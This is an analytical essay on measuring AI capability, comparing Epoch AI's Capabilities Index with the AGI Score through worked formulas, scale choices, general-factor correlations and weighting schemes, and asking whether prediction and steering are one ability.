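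Both players reason perfectly from the answers they get, so the difference of nearly 10 bits comes entirely from how they choose questions. Steering and prediction share a unit here because the goal is to make a good forecast. If the player wanted to finish the game quickly, or to make the other person laugh, bits of log score would be the wrong measure of success.

### One ability without the other

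Evolution is the clearest case of steering without forecasts, at least if we rank outcomes by how well organisms survive and reproduce. Mutations occur whether or not they are useful, and the helpful ones become more common. This process assigns no probabilities, so it has no log score, yet it has produced eyes and wings, which would be extremely unlikely to arise by chance. It still counts as steering even if it is inefficient. Yudkowsky estimates that human engineers with the same 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments would do overwhelmingly better.

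Evolution makes forecasts at most implicitly. An animal whose fur thickens in autumn is ready for a winter that hasn't arrived, but the fur is adapted to past winters. Nothing in evolution would have assigned a probability to a sudden change in climate before it happened.

Evolution doesn't always fit the measure, even when we count it as steering. *Optimization* notes that one version of a gene can beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first. If a population keeps cycling through these versions, the outcomes have no consistent ranking, so we can't say how far up a ranking the population has moved.

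By contrast, an astronomer can give the right minute of an eclipse a probability close to 1, centuries ahead, and earn an excellent log score, but she can't change when it happens. Her optimisation power over eclipses is no higher than that of someone who does nothing. Her forecasts may help her steer other things, such as a trip to see the eclipse, but how much they help depends on whether she wants to go and can afford the fare.

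## Two single scores for AI: the Epoch Capabilities Index and the AGI Score

An astronomer can forecast an eclipse but not move it, so the ability to predict something doesn't always come with the ability to steer it. But AI models that do well on one kind of test usually do well on others. If their skills rise and fall together, a single score could rank them reasonably well even though prediction and steering have no common unit.

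The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) calculates a single score from the results of many existing tests. The AGI Score rates a system on each of a list of human abilities and adds up the ratings.

### How the index compares models that took different tests

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, builds the ECI from benchmarks, which are standard tests such as sets of maths problems or programming tasks. Averaging each model's results wouldn't work, because models take different tests, and one that took only the hardest would look worst. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, avoid this by estimating every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty together. They expect a model's score on a benchmark to be

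score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent.

Suppose every slope is 1. Model A scores 73 percent on an easy test and 50 percent on a medium one, while model B scores 73 percent on the medium test and 50 percent on a hard one. In this formula, a score of 73 percent means the model's ability is one unit above the test's difficulty. B is therefore one unit more able than A, and each test is one unit harder than the last. We can now predict, without testing, that B should score 88 percent on the easy test and A should score 27 percent on the hard one.

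No set of numbers fits real data perfectly, so Ho and colleagues looked for the values with the smallest squared errors. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings. The index has since grown to 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*.

The scale has no natural zero or unit, just as a thermometer doesn't until someone picks two fixed points. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. These are some of the values that Epoch AI has published for models released up to June 2026:

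| Model | Developer | Released | ECI | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | April 2026 | 161.3 | 158.4–170.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | June 2026 | 161.0 | 158.2–169.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | February 2026 | 155.1 | 152.5–163.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | April 2026 | 151.4 | 148.6–158.0 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | November 2024 | 129.3 | 127.0–133.3 |

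The top two are 0.3 points apart, far less than the uncertainty in either score, so the index doesn't show which is more capable.

### What one number assumes

Every slope is positive, so under the formula a model with higher ability does better on every benchmark, apart from noise. Ho and colleagues say that this is "of course not the case", and that they chose one number for simplicity.

The assumption works better than one might expect. The formula accounts for an average of 71 percent of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81 percent on those with more than 40. These figures measure how well one number summarises the data, not how well it predicts new results, because the formula was fitted to these same scores.

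METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long a software task can be, in human working time, before a model usually fails at it. As a harder check, Ho and colleagues used about 60 percent of the models METR had tested to relate the index to this measure, then predicted the task lengths for the rest. Index scores and the logarithm of task length were closely related, with an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for individual benchmarks. So the index, which drew heavily on short questions, also reflected much of what matters in longer software work. METR's measure has since become one of the index's inputs, so it no longer provides an independent check.

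The formula also mispredicts some models' scores. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse than predicted. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models scored below their predictions and Gemini models scored above theirs. Ho and colleagues treat these differences as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates on code and Google DeepMind on tasks with images.

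The choice of benchmarks affects the index too. Splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty would make its questions count about twice as much. The index also has almost no tests of hacking, one of the six abilities that Bostrom thought mattered most for gaining power. In *Domain-specific ECI*, Epoch AI had to add 34 benchmarks to produce a separate cybersecurity score.

The ECI includes only models with at least four benchmark scores between 10 and 90 percent, because scores near the extremes reveal little about a model's exact ability. This rule makes sense for comparing ordinary models, but it makes AI look more uniform than it is by excluding the most uneven systems. A chess program that scored 100 percent on chess puzzles and zero on everything else would get no ECI. The rule also excludes systems too capable for the tests to measure well, such as a machine that scored 99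 percent on every benchmark.

### How much a point is worth

Epoch AI describes the Epoch Capabilities Index as a linear scale, so in theory a gain from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on measuring AI progress, argues, however, that the modelling assumptions determine the size of each step.

We can see why by replacing every ECI value with a number that doubles every ten points, so that models at 130, 140 and 150 become 1, 2 and 4. If we rewrite the formula to match, it predicts exactly the same score for every model on every benchmark, so we can't use the benchmark results to decide which scale is right. But the gain from the second model to the third equals the gain from the first to the second on the old scale, and is twice as large on the new one.

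The choice of scale affects claims about the speed of progress. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year on their original scale, where GPT-5 had 2.65. On a doubling scale, the same steady progress would be exponential growth. Genewein and colleagues call the method a sound framework for extrapolating capabilities. That is reasonable for forecasting benchmark scores, because straight-line forecasts can be checked against later results. But the method doesn't define the "much" in "much more capable than any human", because a ten-point lead has no fixed size outside the formula.

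### A general factor among AI models

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single general intelligence explains the pattern. Statisticians call a single underlying dimension like this a general factor. Among people, it typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in scores across a set of tests.

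AI models show a similar pattern. Epoch AI compared the model rankings from about fifteen benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type, such as two maths tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks of different types.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for the dimensions behind such correlations. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation, then the sum that captures the most of what remains, and so on. The analysis covers benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores each.

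The first component captured about half the variation. The benchmarks that contributed most to it all had positive weights, from 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, which has research-level maths problems, to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions. The second component was only borderline significant compared with random data. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating computers and office work but bad at vision and advanced maths. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, which explains the "Claudiness" in the title.

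The analysis estimated many missing scores from those of the five most similar models. This may have strengthened the main pattern, since an estimated score can't be as surprising as a real one.

The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two earlier studies, both from 2023, that disagreed about the number of factors. Burnell and colleagues found three among language models (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilić found only one. The blog suggests that such studies need tests covering most relevant aspects of intelligence, which psychologists took decades to develop for people, and that AI may need different tests.

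Release dates exaggerate the general factor. Among children of all ages, those with bigger feet know more words, because feet and vocabulary both grow with age. Similarly, a model from 2025 will beat one from 2019 at almost anything. Suppose two skills are unrelated among models released in the same month but both improve over time. If release date spreads the scores s times as widely as everything else does, the correlation between the skills is

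r = s² / (s² + 1).

r is 0.8 when s = 2, which might describe models released over many years, but only 0.2 when s = 0.5, which might describe models released within a few months. Epoch AI acknowledges the problem and notes that METR's results cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025.

### Nobody has tested whether forecasting belongs

The ECI includes long tasks that require a model to act, such as those in the Remote Labor Index and The Agent Company, but none of its 59 benchmarks appears to test forecasting of real events. Neither ForecastBench nor Metaculus's contest is on the list. The three factors that Burnell and colleagues found include neither forecasting nor long tasks. So none of these studies shows whether the models that are best at prediction, in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense, are also best at steering.

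The second component hints that acting and answering questions may be partly separate skills. But it contrasts office work with maths and vision, and a model could be bad at both maths and vision and still forecast elections well. To test the connection directly, researchers could take a few dozen models released within a few months of one another, enter them in a forecasting contest, and give them the same long projects. A high correlation would be good evidence that forecasting and acting skills go together, at least in models of that kind.

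Another difficulty with adding forecasting to the ECI is that nobody knows what the best possible result would be for election forecasts. Epoch rescales benchmarks so that guessing scores zero and, where it knows the error rate, the best possible result scores 100 percent.

### Ten human abilities

The AGI Score measures how closely an AI system matches a person. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as broad and skilled as a well-educated adult's. Its ten abilities come from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of research into how people's results on different mental tests correlate. Each counts for 10 percent, and a system that has all of them in full scores 100 percent.

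| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems, including planning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and updating information | 2 | 4 |
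| Memory storage | Learning and keeping new information | 0 | 0 |
| Memory retrieval | Recalling fluently, without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

These scores date from October 2025, so they don't describe the strongest systems of late 2026, but researchers still rely on them. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) takes its figures from the same set. It also points out that the list leaves out six physical or sensory abilities, including smell, touch and movement, that were in an earlier version of the theory. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately exclude physical abilities to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors or limbs. That is reasonable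 for a test of thinking, but a system could score 100 percent and still be unable to drive to a shop.

The list covers the skills used in prediction and steering more than how well a system predicts and steers. Planning is one of five parts of reasoning, and probability is one of five parts of mathematics. None of the ten abilities is forecasting real events or completing a project that takes several weeks. In Yudkowsky and Soares's engine comparison, this is like inspecting the parts without measuring the engine's power.

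The AGI Score can't measure superintelligence because each ability has a maximum score. GPT-5 already had all ten points for mathematics, so a successor that proved a famous conjecture would gain nothing there. But the maximums also make a score of 100 percent easy to interpret. A system gets it only by earning full marks for all ten abilities, whatever positive weights we give them, though the weights do affect lower scores.

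Few people may meet that standard. If 90 percent of educated adults had each ability in full, and the abilities were unrelated, only 35 percent would have all ten. The true share would be higher, since human abilities tend to be correlated. Hendrycks and colleagues still accept that 100 percent describes someone highly proficient across the whole list, not everyone with a degree.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* calls the definition "Not Consistent", arguing that human cognition isn't general. This objection to the word "general" in AGI doesn't affect what the score measures, which is resemblance to an educated adult.

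### Whether strengths can make up for weaknesses

In an arithmetic mean, a high score on one ability can offset a low score on another. Suppose one system scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 on three abilities, and another scores 0.6 on each. The first has the higher arithmetic mean, 0.63 against 0.60. But the second has the higher geometric mean (the cube root of the product of the three scores), 0.60 against 0.43.

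Both are special cases of a formula that averages the scores after raising them to a power p, then reverses the power:

M = [(x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + x₃ᵖ) / 3]^(1/p).

With p = 1 this is the arithmetic mean, and as p approaches zero it becomes the geometric mean. The balanced system scores higher once p falls below about 0.79, so penalizing weaknesses slightly more than the arithmetic mean does is enough to reverse the result.

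The geometric mean has its own problem, since a single zero makes the total zero. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for memory storage, so they would tie at zero despite GPT-5's large improvements elsewhere. We could replace each zero with a small number, assuming the system has some ability too slight for the test to detect. With 1 percent, GPT-5 gets 39 percent and GPT-4 gets 9 percent. With 0.1 percent, GPT-5 gets 31 percent and GPT-4 gets 4 percent.

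Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90 percent overall and still be badly impaired by having no long-term memory, so they recommend publishing the whole profile with the total. They also compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts. That comparison fits poorly with adding up scores for the parts, because a car without a fuel pump won't run, however good its gearbox is.

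But some strengths do compensate for weaknesses. A model that can't store new memories can reread its notes before each task, and one that recalls facts unreliably can look them up. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they make systems look more general than they are. If we define superintelligence by what a system achieves, a workaround is a weakness only when it fails. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rereading to fail on work that needs weeks of accumulated context, and we could test that by assigning a system such work and seeing whether it finishes.

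An equally weighted score also depends on how the list divides up abilities. The earlier version of the theory treats storing and retrieving long-term memories as one ability. If we combine them in the AGI Score and weight the resulting nine abilities equally, GPT-5 rises from 57 to 61 percent. It stays ahead of GPT-4 because it dominates GPT-4, scoring at least as well on all ten abilities and better on seven, so we can rank the two models without a total.

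### Do correlations make the weights unimportant?

Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider any weighting of abilities arbitrary. They grant that a real, measurable general intelligence underlying performance in many domains would partly solve this problem, but they doubt that it exists. For example, seeing the shapes of objects in a cluttered room takes a lot of sophisticated processing, and they see no clear reason to treat it as the same ability as solving verbal puzzles.

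The correlations among AI models are a partial answer. Suppose two examiners each average ten benchmarks, with none in common. If every pair of benchmarks has the same correlation r and the scores are equally spread out, the correlation between the two averages is

r / [r + (1 − r)/10].

With r = 0.73, this is 0.96, so the examiners rank the models in nearly the same order even though their choices were arbitrary and completely different. With r = 0.2, it is 0.71, and they would often disagree about which of two models is better.

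Chilson and Schwitzgebel are therefore right that the weights are arbitrary, but the choice of weights makes little difference among models from many different years. It matters more among models released around the same time, where the correlations are probably lower. Customers and regulators are also most likely to want to compare those models. If one examiner chose only programming tests and the other only vision tests, they would disagree more than the formula predicts.

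Their point about IQ tests is harder to answer. They argue that doing well at such puzzles is, at best, correlated with some wider ability in humans, which doesn't show that the puzzles measure that ability in anything else. A person who can recite a long list of digits probably has a good working memory for other things too, but a computer may simply have saved the list. The AGI Score faces this problem because its tests are adapted from those for people. Hendrycks and colleagues reduce it by testing many narrow abilities separately, but they can't assume that each result means what it would mean in a person.

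### Uneven scores and crossed rankings

Suppose an AI agent succeeds at 80 percent of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of tasks in writing the code that delivers finished models to users. People often call results like these a jagged profile, meaning a mixture of abilities far above and far below those of humans.

But uneven scores alone don't refute a single scale. The ECI's formula would produce both figures for one model if writing the code were harder than monitoring the runs. With a slope of 0.1 for both kinds of task, the gap in difficulty would have to be about 25 points. A human engineer might also succeed more often at monitoring. To show that the agent's profile is jagged in the relevant sense, we would need to know how people do at the same tasks.

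A single scale fails when A beats B at one task but B beats A at another, both by more than chance can explain. Claude and Gemini models showed this pattern on software and images, though the effect was modest. The effect is much larger between AI and people. Almost anyone can look at a picture of a ball on some ramps and say which bucket it will land in, but most people do badly on GPQA Diamond. Many AI models have shown the opposite pattern, so no single difficulty for each test can fit the results of both the people and those models.

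The ECI is of limited use in defining superintelligence because it ranks AI models against one another, and its fixed points are two AI models. A system could score much higher on the index by improving at science questions and programming, and still be worse than a child at judging where a ball will roll.

### Systems built in a different way

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. In what it calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all the abilities at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

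Epoch AI regards the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on programming didn't also make its models exceptional at advanced maths. Stronger evidence is that developers spend heavily on specialised training data for particular industries, which they would have less reason to do if every skill improved together. One possible test is to check whether scores on an unusual benchmark that developers haven't trained for follow the general factor. This is hard because outsiders don't know what the training data contained.

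Even in the deep world, the factor might hold only for systems built like today's. The models in the index are mostly large neural networks that learned from similar collections of human writing and then practised similar tasks. Among family cars, more powerful engines usually go with higher top speeds. A tractor can have a more powerful engine than any of them and still be slower, because it was designed for a different purpose. From family cars alone, we might conclude that power and speed were one quality.

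AlphaGo was an exception to the pattern, since it played Go better than any person and could do nothing else. A broader system could be an exception too. Suppose a developer trained an AI entirely in simulated factories and laboratories, without any human text. It might become extremely good at controlling equipment and designing experiments but fail every benchmark that requires reading. Its ECI would be very low, if it could be given one at all, but we couldn't infer from the high correlations among language models that it was weak at steering.
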